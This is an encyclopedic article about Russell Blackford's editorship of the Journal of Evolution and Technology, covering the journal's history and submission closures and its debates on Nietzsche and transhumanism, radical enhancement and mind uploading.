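# Russell Blackford as Editor of the Journal of Evolution and Technology, 2008–2021

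## The journal, its publisher and how Blackford ran it

Russell Blackford, born in Sydney in 1954, is an Australian philosopher, legal scholar and science fiction critic. He edited the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* (JET) from January 2008 until 2021. In his first year as editor, he finished a doctoral thesis at Monash University on the philosophy of human enhancement, one of the journal's main subjects.

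JET was a peer-reviewed online journal about the ways technology might change the human species. Its publisher, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), is a think tank founded in 2004 that calls its outlook "technoprogressive". In *THE DAY HAS COME!*, a 2021 letter to supporters, the IEET's director explained the word as a belief that the best futures need social as well as technological progress. He recalled that the founders had expected a long political struggle with critics of human enhancement such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama. The IEET therefore had a side in one of the main arguments the journal covered.

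Much of the journal's vocabulary comes from transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go far beyond present human capacities. A posthuman is a being, descended from or made by humans, whose capacities greatly exceed ours. Mind uploading means copying or moving a person's mind to a computer, usually by scanning the brain and running a whole brain emulation, a model detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks. A superintelligence would greatly exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. The singularity is a supposed period of very rapid change that begins once machines or enhanced minds can improve intelligence.

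### Names and editors

Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the journal in early 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Its first publisher was the World Transhumanist Association, a nonprofit that the two men had also founded (Lomeña, 2007, *Interview with Nick Bostrom and David Pearce*). According to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*, the IEET took control in November 2004 and changed the name to the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The new name may be slightly older, since it appears in a 2003 copyright line on an early contents page (Journal of Evolution and Technology, 2003).

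The economist Robin Hanson took over as chief editor when the journal had published only two articles, the second of them his own. In a message announcing his appointment, Hanson wrote that the journal used peer review and aimed for a reputation for academic quality. He asked for expert volunteers to review papers because the subject crossed so many disciplines. The slowest evaluation up to then had taken three weeks.

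Accounts of who came next differ slightly. Blackford's first editorial, *Celebrating our past, imagining our future* (2008), which the IEET posted on its site, names four predecessors: Bostrom, Hanson, Mark Walker and James Hughes. The journal's present staff list five editors-in-chief, in the order Bostrom, Hanson, Hughes, Blackford, Walker. The two lists are consistent if Walker has held the post twice, before Hughes and again after Blackford, and the staff list includes only his second term. Hughes, Blackford's immediate predecessor, stayed on as associate editor while also serving as the IEET's executive director.

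### What Blackford inherited

Each of the journal's first twelve volumes, from March 1998 to September 2002, consisted of a single article. In the first, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote about when computer hardware would match the human brain. In June 1998, Hanson discussed whether a singularity was "just around the corner". Bostrom's paper on existential risks, published in March 2002, analysed the ways humanity might go extinct and related hazards. In April 2005 the journal published Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, which begins with the ancient human desire to acquire new capacities.

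Blackford wrote in 2008 that articles from his predecessors' years "were – and are – frequently cited", but he was praising his own journal and gave no figures. The evidence is somewhat better for Bostrom's 2005 history, which Pearson Longman reprinted in 2011 in a textbook on academic writing.

Blackford's judgement as an editor begins to show only in the issues from about 2009 onwards. Neither these papers nor most of what JET published in 2008 reflects it, because almost all of that material had been accepted before he arrived. He still had to edit it, often working closely with authors whose first language was not English.

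### From submission to publication

Blackford told readers in 2008 that contributors did not need to work in academia, though in his second general editorial, *Seven Years and Counting* (2015), he called academic employment the "default expectation". Submissions had to bear more or less directly on the human or posthuman future. He accepted full articles, reviews and short commentaries on papers that JET had already published, but preferred contributors to get in touch before submitting anything unusual.

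The next step was peer review, for which Blackford had to find referees who knew the relevant field. For JET, that could be philosophy, law, neuroscience, robotics or theology. He wrote in 2008 that he rejected most submissions because they fell below the required standard. The journal's present staff put the acceptance rate at roughly 20% over its whole history, not just Blackford's years.

If the referees' reports were favourable, the author might revise the paper, and Blackford then edited it. In *Transhumanism and The Journal of Evolution and Technology*, an essay for the IEET, Blackford (2014) described working closely with authors to make their papers clear to "a highly educated but diverse audience". Accepted papers usually went up on the site within a week or two, because Blackford did not wait for a complete issue. Most of the delay came between submission and acceptance.

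An issue of JET therefore stayed open while papers arrived. The most extreme example is 22(1), the special issue on minds and machines. Its editorial and first five articles came out in November 2011, and four more articles followed in December. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt's paper on open-source AGI appeared in February 2012, Matthew Lucas's paper on neuroprosthetics and children in June 2012, and Linda MacDonald Glenn's afterword in May 2013. The pages run continuously from 1 to 148, so each paper could have its final page numbers as soon as it was published.

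This suited authors, who did not have to wait for one another, but it makes the journal awkward to cite because papers in the same issue carry three different years. It also hid delays. Blackford said he planned to publish one volume a year with an irregular number of issues, but no new volume opened in 2012, and 23(1) began only in July 2013.

### The special issues

Regular issues took whatever came in and passed review. Special issues grew out of conferences or out of calls for papers on a set topic. Two were already well advanced when Blackford's first summer as editor came round. In Blackford (2008), in *Latest issue of JET*, he reported in July that he was finishing one based on a Stanford conference about human enhancement and human rights, and another on transhumanism under the editorship of Sky Marsen. (The journal's contents list gives the first of these a date of May 2008, so the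 printed dates from that year are not exact.)

The contents list of the Journal of Evolution and Technology shows six special issues between 2008 and 2019. It identifies Marsen as guest editor of one. For the others, it shows only who wrote the introductions, editorials and afterwords, and these writers may or may not have chosen the papers.

| Issue | Dates | Subject | Editor or author of the framing pieces |
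|---|---|---|---|
| 18(1) | May 2008 | Human enhancement and human rights | James Hughes (introduction) |
| 19(1) | September 2008 | Technology and the posthuman condition | Sky Marsen (guest editor) |
| 21(1) | January to July 2010 | Nietzsche and European posthumanisms | Russell Blackford (editorial) |
| 22(1) | November 2011 to May 2013 | Minds and machines | Russell Blackford (editorial), Linda MacDonald Glenn (afterword) |
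| 24(1) | February 2014 | Technological unemployment and a basic income guarantee | James Hughes (introduction) |
| 24(3) | September 2014 | Nonhuman personhood | George Dvorsky (introduction) |

In March 2009 JET published Stefan Sorgner's article on Nietzsche, the overhuman and transhumanism, which began a longer exchange. JET published commentaries by Max More, Michael Hauskeller and Bill Hibbard in January 2010, and a further article by Sorgner, on transhumanism and posthumanism, that October.

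Hughes, who also ran the publisher, introduced two of the six special issues and contributed an article to the one on unemployment. Between 2008 and 2019, Blackford wrote five editorials and five book reviews for JET, but no research articles.

### Backlogs and closures

JET charged authors nothing and sold no subscriptions. In his blog post *Journal of Evolution and Technology currently closed for submissions*, Blackford (2016) explained that the journal ran mainly on volunteer labour and what little the IEET could spare. He was unpaid and fitted the editing around other projects.

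A backlog had built up before Blackford took over, during what he called a transitional period in the editorial team, and he spent much of 2008 clearing it. He also had trouble getting referees' reports. That December he described these problems as "teething troubles" that were largely over, but they continued. In September 2014 he conceded that first decisions were sometimes slower than he wished, and a year later the backlog had "grown quite large". He gave three causes in 2015: the difficulty of getting expert advice across so many disciplines, other responsibilities in his own life, and too few resources for the number of papers coming in. Hanson had raised the first problem in 1998, when the journal had published only two articles.

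His remedy was to close JET to submissions, first from September 2015 until the end of that year. He promised to consider everything received by the end of August and suggested that authors who were about to submit might try other journals. On 9 August 2016 he closed it again until the beginning of 2017. If it reopened in January 2016 as planned, JET was closed to submissions for more than half of the sixteen months from September 2015 to December 2016.

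Blackford thought the first closure had worked "quite well", and JET's output supports this view at first. The journal published 13 items in 2015 and 13 in 2016, counting editorials and reviews. (It published 27 in 2014, but 18 of those were in two special issues.) Output then fell to 6 items in 2017, 3 in 2018 and 4 in 2019. Turning authors away for months at a time probably contributed to the drop in 2017. It is a weaker explanation for 2018 and 2019, and the number of published papers does not show whether the journal was short of good submissions or of editorial time.

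Money alone does not seem to have solved the journal's problems either. In 2016 Blackford wrote that occasional closures looked like the best solution until the IEET received "a large infusion of funds". In 2017 a benefactor, Klaus Otten, left the institute what its director later called a very substantial gift for the study of human enhancement and artificial intelligence, but JET's output kept shrinking. In a 2021 letter, the director linked the gift to the institute's research on those subjects and announced three new programmes at the University of Massachusetts Boston, with postdoctoral fellows and dissertation awards.

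By his own count, Blackford had published thirteen issues by September 2015, including issue 17(1), which opened in the month of his appointment. Counting the same way gives 21 issues by November 2019.

### The handover and the renamed journal

The old site of the Journal of Evolution and Technology stops in November 2019. The last paper on its front page is Zachary Biondi's "Machines and Non-Identity Problems", in 29(2). The page has no entries for 2020 or 2021 and does not list volume 30, which the yearly numbering would assign to 2020.

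The journal's leadership changed in 2021. The entry for the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* (JEET) on TU Delft's research portal lists Steven Umbrello as managing editor from March of that year, a job that Marcelo Rinesi had done under Blackford. In a letter that year, the IEET announced that it was relaunching JET as JEET, with two issues planned for the autumn. The letter describes the relaunch as part of the institute's new programme of work and does not mention a change of editor-in-chief, so it does not show whether Blackford's departure prompted the relaunch or resulted from it. Walker is now editor-in-chief.

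Blackford still wrote for the journal after it was renamed the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies (JEET). Its special issue *Radical Person Engineering and Philosophy*, published on 2 December 2021, includes his 24-page article on how to think about radical enhancement. JEET's site now hosts papers from his time as editor and gives their citations under the current title, so a reader may find his 2015 editorial credited to a journal name that did not yet exist.

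According to its *About the Journal* page, the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies (JEET) still charges authors nothing and now specifies double-blind review, in which author and referee do not know each other's identity. Its statement of scope includes several research areas that would have been familiar to Blackford's contributors, among them moral enhancement, artificial persons, robots and employment, and personal identity. It also covers research ethics and the governance of technology.

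Recent issues of the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies (JEET) mix the old speculative subjects with more immediate ones. *Special Issue of JEET* (2025) announced a collection linked to a conference on existential threats and other disasters in Budva, Montenegro, in May 2024. *Vol. 36 No. 1* (31 January 2026) has an article on the moral value of becoming a multiplanetary species, as well as papers on academic publishing in the era of ChatGPT, information security for small firms that use AI, and AI-assisted surgery.

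## Blackford's editorial position and the debate over enhancement

Blackford explained what JET was for in four texts: his general editorials of December 2008 and September 2015, the editorial to the Nietzsche issue in January 2010, and an essay for the IEET in September 2014. All four are based on what he called technologically mediated evolution, the idea that technology and deliberate choice are starting to change the human species and could change it much faster than natural selection does.

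### Technologically mediated evolution

In the 2008 editorial on the IEET's site, Blackford wrote that humanity was about to begin, or had already begun, "a new form of evolution", caused by technologies that work their way inwards and alter bodies and minds. He meant changes far more comprehensive than those that come from learning to use a new tool, when practice reshapes pathways in the brain. In 2014 his examples ranged from genetic engineering and drugs that improve thinking to mind uploading.

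Blackford (2010) wrote in *Nietzsche and European Posthumanisms* that there is "no legitimate controversy" about the facts of biological evolution, and he did not offer his idea of a new, technology-driven process as a rival to Darwin. Biological evolution works through mechanisms such as natural selection and genetic drift (random change in how common a gene is), and it has no designer or goal. The new process would be much faster and partly deliberate, since people would design the technologies behind it.

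"Evolution" is a loose word for this process. Biologists use it for heritable change in a population, and a drug that improves someone's memory doesn't change what their children inherit. Blackford's definition covers any technology that changes human capacities, whether or not the change is inherited. It is easy to argue that the process has begun if stimulants and cochlear implants count, but much harder if it requires a new species. Blackford saw this difficulty, and in 2008 he asked how far the process was under way, given how much people already used technology to alter their bodies.

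Transhumanists generally welcome the prospect of technologically mediated evolution. Blackford left open whether it would be good or bad, or whether it "resists moral evaluation". A person can expect it and dread it. A pessimist can also support enhancement. In the JET article *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, Verdoux (2009) defended a moral imperative to pursue enhancement technologies while arguing that progress is an illusion and humanity's prospects are poor.

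The definition hardly changed in seven years, but Blackford became more explicit about the dangers. In 2008 he accepted scepticism, caution and concern as reasonable responses without naming any particular hazard. In January 2010 he asked whether people might have a responsibility to avoid creating posthumans. He was bluntest in the 2014 essay, where he wrote that no serious person should doubt that every path from human to posthuman intelligence carries risks, "possibly on a global scale", and asked whether mind uploading makes sense under scientific and logical scrutiny. He gave no such warning in the 2015 editorial, but he invited "cautious, unsympathetic, or skeptical" work. These are short texts for different occasions, so the differences may reflect his readers as much as any change of mind. He wrote the 2014 essay for the IEET's site, where many readers probably needed less persuading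 about the benefits than about the risks.

### The case for publishing speculative work

Blackford never set out his argument for the journal in numbered steps. Assembled from the 2008 and 2014 texts, it goes like this:

1. Technologically mediated evolution is a plausible idea, but people who take it seriously disagree about it.
2. Critics and admirers can best test a disputed idea when they have it in its strongest form.
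3. Few journals let proponents of this idea develop it in detail and with rigour.
4. JET should therefore give proponents that opportunity, and it should print their critics too.

In these texts, Blackford called the idea "increasingly familiar and plausible" but did not argue that it was plausible. Familiarity is not evidence, and success with modest technologies is weak evidence that radical ones are possible. A working cochlear implant, for example, does not show that a computer could run a person's mind. The argument can still work with a weaker premise, that even an unlikely idea can be worth examining because it would matter a great deal if true.

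The premise that ideas should be tested in their strongest forms is sound as far as it goes, since refuting a careless version of an idea does not refute the careful one. But publication in a peer-reviewed journal gives a speculative claim some academic standing, and outsiders may not notice that a referee can find a paper rigorous without thinking its conclusion likely. The policy also depends on capable critics replying.

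Blackford's claim that proponents had few other outlets held up worse than his other claims. In 2015 he repeated the founders' view that many journals would shun such work, but gave no evidence of what other journals were rejecting. Blackford (2021) later described in *Destiny and Desire* how philosophers' interest in enhancement had grown since the 1990s. MIT Press published books on both sides of the question during his editorship, including his own. By the middle of his term, serious authors writing about enhancement had other places to publish, though those writing about mind uploading probably had fewer.

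Another objection is that JET was not a neutral venue. In 2008 Blackford called *The New Atlantis*, an American journal about technology and ethics, "technophobic", and wrote that JET would not try to serve its readers. An author who shared that journal's outlook had some reason to expect an unfriendly reading. JET's associate editor ran its publisher, which was openly technoprogressive, and by Blackford's account all four of his predecessors had made distinguished contributions to transhumanism. Blackford did not pretend that JET was neutral. He said it was unusual in the room it gave to "radical proponents of new technology".

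However, his argument requires a fair chance for critics, not neutrality. The published record is some evidence that they got one, since JET printed substantial criticism of transhumanism, including some aimed at people who had run the journal. Only the rejected submissions could show whether the journal held critics to a higher standard.

### The exchange over Nietzsche

The best example of the policy in practice began with an attack on a view held by Bostrom, one of JET's founders. In his 2005 history of transhumanism, he had found only "surface-level similarities" between transhumanism and the philosophy of Friedrich Nietzsche. Nietzsche's overhuman (*Übermensch*, often translated as "Superman") is the higher being that his character Zarathustra urges humanity to bring about. In *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*, Sorgner (2009) argued that the overhuman and the posthuman were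 fundamentally alike.

Sorgner, then at the University of Erfurt, began with what the two outlooks share. Both treat human nature as unfinished and values as open to revision. Both respect science and want people to keep improving themselves, which Nietzsche called overcoming. They also accept that people have different ideas of perfection, though Nietzsche and Bostrom both admired the well-rounded Renaissance type.

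Sorgner made a narrower claim about the posthuman. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary had described "transhumans" as an evolutionary link to a posthuman era. Sorgner matched these with Nietzsche's "higher humans", such as Goethe, who prepare the way for the overhuman as a new species. Bostrom's posthuman, by contrast, is a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology, and a living person might become one. Sorgner conceded that this did not fit Nietzsche, who thought that every species had fixed limits. Sorgner had set out to correct Bostrom, but on his own account the deep similarity with Nietzsche holds only for some other transhumanists.

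Sorgner also wrote that transhumanists had not explained why they wanted posthumans. In Nietzsche's philosophy, the overhuman replaces the Christian afterlife as something to live for. Sorgner suspected that the only ultimate justification for wanting posthumans was personal, in that some people would find their lives meaningful as ancestors of a posthuman.

In *JET* in June 2009, Blackford (2009) called for responses and suggested that authors might also consider thinkers such as Marx, Heidegger and Habermas. Full-length articles would go through peer review, while the editors would choose responses of under 2,000 words on merit, without peer review. The replies by Max More, Michael Hauskeller and Bill Hibbard were short responses, so no referee assessed them. *JET* ran the short responses under the heading "Peer Commentaries", which could easily lead a reader to think they had been peer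 reviewed.

Blackford did not take sides in his editorial. He thought it unclear what Nietzsche would have made of technologically mediated evolution, and he was more interested in the purpose of transhumanism. "What, after all, is the point of the transhumanist movement?" he asked in the journal, which had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. He asked whether transhumanism should try to supply a meaningful life or aim at something more modest, such as accurate prediction or flexible thinking about the future.

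In *The Overhuman in the Transhuman*, More (2010) answered a historical question that Sorgner had left open by reporting that Nietzsche had directly influenced his thinking. More had introduced the word "transhumanism" around 1990, unaware that Julian Huxley had used it earlier. His account is good first-hand evidence that Nietzsche influenced one important transhumanist, but such influence does not establish a deep similarity between their ideas. More admitted that he had borrowed selectively. He rejected eternal recurrence, Nietzsche's idea that everything repeats endlessly, as bizarre and incompatible with progress.

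Bostrom had distanced transhumanism from Nietzsche because he thought its concern for the welfare of all made it at least as close to the utilitarian John Stuart Mill. More also replied to this point, arguing that transhumanism could be either utilitarian or Nietzschean. A utilitarian transhumanist has a duty to help others, whereas a Nietzschean one might help them out of an overflow of strength.

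In *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, Hauskeller (2010) agreed with Bostrom. He argued that transhumanists want to make the world better by familiar standards such as health, happiness and long life, whereas Nietzsche despised such reformers, called Mill a "blockhead" and wanted to overturn the standards themselves. Transhumanists who hope to upload their minds suppose that what matters about a person could leave the body, but the overhuman knows himself to be "entirely body". Nietzsche also scorned the promise of immortality for everyone, because he thought most people did not deserve it. Hauskeller's most damaging point was that the overhuman is a rare individual, strong enough to want his whole life over again exactly as it was, and not a future species.

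Hauskeller ended by saying that Sorgner had claimed Nietzsche would have favoured genetic engineering, but Sorgner had written only that he could not rule this out.

Hibbard made a different distinction, arguing that the overhuman is an ideal that no one can ever reach, while posthumans will actually exist (*Nietzsche's overhuman is an ideal whereas posthumans will be real*, 2010). He recommended Thomas Hobbes as a more useful intellectual ancestor than Nietzsche for transhumanists who worry that enhancement will create extreme inequality, because Hobbes's social contract is meant to bring stability and security.

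Blackford had invited Sorgner to answer everyone, including Blackford himself, and Sorgner (2010) did so that October in the nineteen-page *Beyond Humanism*. Against Hauskeller, he pointed out that Nietzsche described humanity as a link between animals and the overhuman, and tried to develop a theory of evolution in his notebooks. On politics, he conceded that Nietzsche's vision leads to a society in which most people work to support a small creative class, and he feared that an overly libertarian transhumanism could produce a similar divide. He also criticized Blackford for calling Nietzsche a scientific materialist, but Blackford had applied the phrase to people who seek meaning without Christianity, not to Nietzsche.

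Nietzsche had expected education to bring about the overhuman, and Sorgner's main new argument was that genetic enhancement has the same structure as education. In both, parents make decisions for a child who cannot yet decide. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had objected that people can undo the effects of their upbringing but not of their genes. Sorgner thought he was wrong on both counts. Surgeons can give some people with inherited deafness an implant that lets them hear, and gene therapy had modestly improved the sight of a 23-year-old man with an inherited form of blindness. A mother tongue is very hard to lose, and some psychological damage from childhood is permanent. Sorgner concluded that Nietzsche would plausibly have welcomed technological means as well.

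The examples show that reversibility does not neatly separate genes from upbringing, but they are weaker evidence about Nietzsche. By Sorgner's own account, higher humans must work hard to develop what chance has given them, and nobody can do that work before birth. Nietzsche could have accepted everything Sorgner said about reversibility and still preferred education for this reason.

Blackford was pleased with the results. When the Nietzsche issue was complete, Blackford (2010), in *New Issue of JET Now Available*, recommended two pieces that pulled in opposite directions: More's commentary, and a historical study by Ilia Stambler, who found it difficult to accept Nietzsche as a forerunner of transhumanism. The argument later moved to *The Agonist*, the journal of the Nietzsche Circle, and in 2017 Yunus Tuncel edited a collection called *Nietzsche and Transhumanism: Precursor or Enemy?*

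Scholars have not agreed on how Nietzsche relates to transhumanism. In *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*, Manuel Knoll accepts, contrary to Bostrom, that human enhancement was central to Nietzsche's thought, but rejects Sorgner's view that the overhuman is a new species. Elise Bohan sees few strong conceptual links between Nietzsche and transhumanism, and concludes that he was a "weak proto-transhumanist".

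### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Issue 21(2), which opened with Sorgner's answer, also contained an attack on one of transhumanism's central aims. The philosopher Nicholas Agar had defended parents' freedom to enhance their children in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004). In *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), he summarised the case from his new book, *Humanity's End*, against radical enhancement, which he defined as raising human abilities to levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible. He wrote that he was curious to see what reaction he would get in a journal read by some of radical enhancement's most committed advocates.

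Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, explained the reasoning in Agar's book to JET's readers. Agar holds that human culture, relationships and morality are valuable from a human point of view, whether or not other beings would care about them. He argues that radical enhancement could produce a new species, and that we have no evidence its members would share those values. They might also feel free to use unenhanced people, if they were as far above them as people are above chimpanzees. For example, people who expected to live for many centuries would have a motive to test medical treatments on people who did not. Because the outcome is unknown and possibly terrible, Agar thinks advocates of radical enhancement must show that a good outcome is very probable.

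Bronstein, from New Mexico State University, found "much to admire" in the book but did not accept all of it. Agar defines a species by its members' ability and desire to reproduce with one another, and Bronstein doubted that this would mean much in a future where most reproduction happened in a laboratory. Bronstein suggested instead defining a species as a group that takes part in the same social life and passes it on. Bronstein also argued that people too poor to get treatment for malaria will not be choosing whether to enhance themselves.

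Agar directed *Humanity's End* mainly against Ray Kurzweil, Aubrey de Grey and two former editors of JET, Bostrom and James Hughes. Blackford published both Agar's summary of the book and a largely favourable review of it, which is the best evidence that critics could get a fair hearing in JET.

### Blackford's own view of enhancement

Blackford wrote about enhancement as a reviewer and author as well as an editor. For JET, he reviewed books including Zoltan Istvan's novel *The Transhumanist Wager* and Mark Coeckelbergh's *Human Being @ Risk*. His review of Coeckelbergh (Blackford 2013, *Book review*) presented the book's subject as the political significance of technologies that could transform human capacities. His own *Humanity Enhanced* (2014) took up a similar question about genetic choice in liberal democracies. In 2021 he returned to radical enhancement in *At the Dawn of a Great Transition*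 and answered Agar at length in "Destiny and Desire".

Blackford and Agar agree that no values bind us independently of what anyone cares about. But Blackford doubts that humans share a rich enough set of values for Agar's purpose. He argues that if they do, those values may include a wish to escape human limits, and that having human values does not commit anyone to valuing being human. He is also unconvinced that enhancement would split the species. People who did not age might marry mostly among themselves, but class and culture already keep people apart in much the same way.

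Blackford takes another of Agar's arguments more seriously. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches us things we could not have learned in any other way and also changes the standards by which we judge it. A radically enhanced person might be glad of the decision only because the enhancement had changed that person's values. Blackford replies that people often make choices like this, for instance when they become parents or join the army, and that most of us already value some openness to change. He accepts, however, that there is reason to hesitate because nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement, whereas would-be parents can watch other parents.

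Blackford weighs this against the harm of leaving things as they are. People function near their peak for only a couple of decades, and the decline that follows is a side effect of evolution, which acts only weakly on what happens after reproduction. Agar and de Grey predict that people freed from ageing would develop an extreme fear of death, which Blackford regards as speculation. His point about ageing also weakens Agar's view of where the burden of proof lies, since doing nothing causes large and certain harm.

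Blackford was just as skeptical of grand claims from transhumanists. In *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014), Ted Chu argued that humanity should serve cosmic evolution by creating intelligent "cosmic beings". Blackford could find no source for this obligation, and wrote that people who do not share Chu's goals have no duty to adopt them. He was equally impatient with the suggestion that dissatisfaction with the human condition must come from hatred or contempt. His main example of this suggestion was a 2014 book by Hauskeller, whose commentary he had published in 2010.

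He proposes reaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, with pauses to take stock and decide whether to continue. One condition is that the changes must not undermine people's empathy for one another, because without it humans and posthumans might end up in open conflict. Agar also endorses moderate enhancement, so the two could support the same next steps while disagreeing about where those steps should lead.

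Proceeding in stages does not remove the problem of transformative choice. At each pause, people would judge the results by values that the previous stage had altered, and the first generation might have rejected what the last became. Moving slowly limits the damage from any one mistake and gives later generations examples to learn from, but it cannot rule out that outcome. Blackford is less troubled by this than Agar. He points out that earlier generations might have prevented the decline of many sexual taboos if they had seen it coming.

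## What the journal published on mind uploading

Most arguments about mind uploading concern whether a computer emulating someone's brain would be conscious and, if so, whether it would be the same person or only a copy. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, treats these questions separately, since a machine could be conscious and still be a different person.

JET published its main papers on both questions in its November 2011 special issue on minds and machines. ISPR's *Call* (2011), a reposting of the call for papers, lists Blackford and the bioethicist Linda MacDonald Glenn as joint guest editors. The call described three routes to greater intelligence. People could alter the brain with drugs, genes or new tissue, add devices to the body, or create "mind-children", machine minds either built or made by people uploading themselves. It raised the questions of whether uploading was possible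 and what these technologies would mean for personal identity and legal personhood. It did not mention consciousness, the main subject of Nicholas Agar's paper.

When the issue was complete, Blackford reminded readers in Skeptic Ink's *JET news* (2013) that the views in JET were not necessarily his and its authors often argued for things that were "somewhat 'out there'". In his 2014 essay, he publicly asked whether uploading makes sense.

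### Agar's wager

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, gave JET's readers a version of an argument from his book *Humanity's End*, which he called Searle's Wager. His target was the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to replace their brains with electronics and become millions of times more intelligent. Agar does not try to prove that uploading is impossible. He argues that a sensible person would refuse it even if it would probably work:

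1. If computers cannot think, anyone who uploads and destroys the original brain dies, and an unconscious machine takes that person's place.
2. People deciding whether to upload will not be certain that computers can think.
3. People who refuse will still have long, healthy and moderately enhanced lives.
4. The extra benefits of a successful upload will not seem large enough to justify the risk of death.
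5. It is therefore irrational to upload.

The doubt about computers comes from the philosopher John Searle. He imagines sitting in a locked room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to write in reply to the ones he receives. His replies convince people outside that someone in the room understands Chinese, but he understands none of it. Searle concludes that a computer cannot think merely by following rules for handling symbols.

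Agar's argument requires only a real chance that Searle is right, and Kurzweil himself concedes that science cannot fully settle questions about consciousness. Agar suspects that many philosophers of mind reject Searle's argument, but he thinks they should take the disagreement of intelligent colleagues seriously. Someone who is 80% confident that computers can think may still have to allow a 20% chance that they cannot. Agar models his argument on Pascal's Wager, in which the infinite reward of heaven makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. The stakes in Agar's version are finite, so a tiny probability that Searle is right would not be enough.

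He also doubts that experiments would help. If surgeons put a chip in place of the part of a patient's brain that does arithmetic, the patient would still become aware of each answer and might not notice that the thinking behind it had stopped. Replacing the rest of the brain piece by piece could then resemble Alzheimer's disease without the failures that alert patients to it. Asking the uploads would not settle the matter either, because an unconscious machine that copied human behaviour would also claim to be conscious.

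Agar expects people who refuse uploading to live long lives. He relies on Aubrey de Grey's idea of longevity escape velocity, the point at which new therapies add more than a year to people's remaining lives each year. Agar thinks we will probably reach that point before uploading becomes possible, since uploading would require a complete neuroscience. Candidates for uploading would then risk losing centuries of life. He accepts that someone dying of cancer might sensibly take the risk, an exception he credits to Mark Walker.

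Agar's case that the extra benefits are modest begins with a lottery example. Most people would not swap a one-in-ten chance of $1,000,000 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100,000,000, although the expected return is $100,000 either way. The bigger prize is not worth a hundred times as much to them. Similarly, he thinks moderate enhancements would satisfy most of people's actual desires, such as living longer, avoiding disease and learning languages easily.

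Agar sets out the possible outcomes in a table but puts no values on them. The values below are illustrative, with death at 0, a long, moderately enhanced life at 100, and confidence at 80%, as in his example.

| Choice | Computers can think (80%) | Computers cannot think (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Upload, if success is slightly better than refusing | 110 | 0 | 88 |
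| Upload, if success is much better than refusing | 200 | 0 | 160 |

The result depends on the assumption about extra benefits. Uploading is the better bet when a successful upload's life is worth more than 1/*p* times the life the person gives up, where *p* is the probability of success. That threshold is 125 at 80% confidence and about 105 at 95%. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011) likewise treats the comparison of expected payoffs as the crucial premise. If refusing is worth only 5 to the terminal patient, even the slightly better upload has a much higher expected payoff, at 88.

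The lottery does not show that the benefits are as small as Agar's argument requires. Its two chances differ by a factor of a hundred, whereas the uploader gives up a certainty for an 80% chance. A choice between a certain $1,000,000 and an 80% chance of $100,000,000 would be a closer match, and many people would find it much harder.

Agar has another reason for putting a low value on success. Radically enhanced people might stop caring about their children, or about the political ideals they once valued most. This extends his general case against radical enhancement, and it may be the better argument. But if this argument makes a successful upload worth less than 100, refusing is right even for someone certain that computers can think, and the wager is unnecessary.

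People could avoid the wager by making a copy and keeping the original brain. Agar objects to this on political grounds, because he sees little chance of a stable society in which uploads grow more powerful at an accelerating rate while ordinary humans barely change. He and the philosopher Neil Levy also debated the wager itself in the journal *AI and Society*. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014) covered their exchange in three posts.

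### Walker on copies

In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011), a former editor of JET, lists three conditions for uploading to work. Computers must be able to support thought and consciousness, a scan must be able to capture the information that matters about a person, and the person must be able to survive the process. He assumes the first two and argues only that a person can survive the process.

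Walker reasons that if a person could survive a move from one human body to another, the same person could survive a move to a computer that supports consciousness. He can therefore use older thought experiments about changing bodies. In the best known, by Derek Parfit, a machine on Earth records and destroys a traveller's body, and another builds an exact replica on Mars. Philosophers disagree about whether the traveller survives, because some think survival requires the same body and others think it requires continuity of memory, belief and personality.

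Walker challenges the bodily view with a case in which aliens tell you that you will have a massive stroke tonight. They cannot prevent it, but they can make a replica of you with healthy arteries, on condition that only one body survives. Most people Walker asked preferred to save the replica. If they are choosing selfishly, he argues, they must expect to survive as the replica. In another case, people discover that aliens have been replacing everyone's body each night. Few would conclude that they were one day old and had no children to look after.

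The harder problem is that one scan can produce several people. Suppose a scanner destroys your brain and technicians load the data into two robots. The robots are two individuals, so they cannot both be numerically identical to you, and neither has a better claim to be you.

Walker answers by distinguishing a type from its tokens. *Hamlet* is a type, and every printed copy is a token of it. On his view, a person is also a type, and each body or computer running that person's mind is a token. Both robots are you in the sense that they belong to the same type, but neither is the token that was scanned, which no longer exists. If the scanner had left your brain intact, the original would have a stronger claim to be you than either robot, because it would be the same token as well as the same type.

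This avoids an arbitrary choice between the robots, but people, unlike *Hamlet*, change. Walker concentrates on the moment when the copies wake up, and accepts that their experiences will soon diverge. After ten years they might have different friends and politics, and he gives no rule for when they would stop being the same type. A more practical difficulty is that a robot about to be destroyed may not take much comfort in the other's survival.

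In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object that could have many instances, as a book has many copies. Walker readily makes that comparison. But Goldwater adds that the leading theories of personal identity assume that a mind is a concrete particular, so accepting uploading would mean giving up those theories.

Walker's account challenges one assumption in Agar's wager, that a person either survives uploading or does not. If Walker is right, an uploader can survive as a type while dying as a token. Walker does not address the doubt about machine consciousness, because he assumes that computers can be conscious. His account also slightly supports Agar's case, since even a successful uploader loses something.

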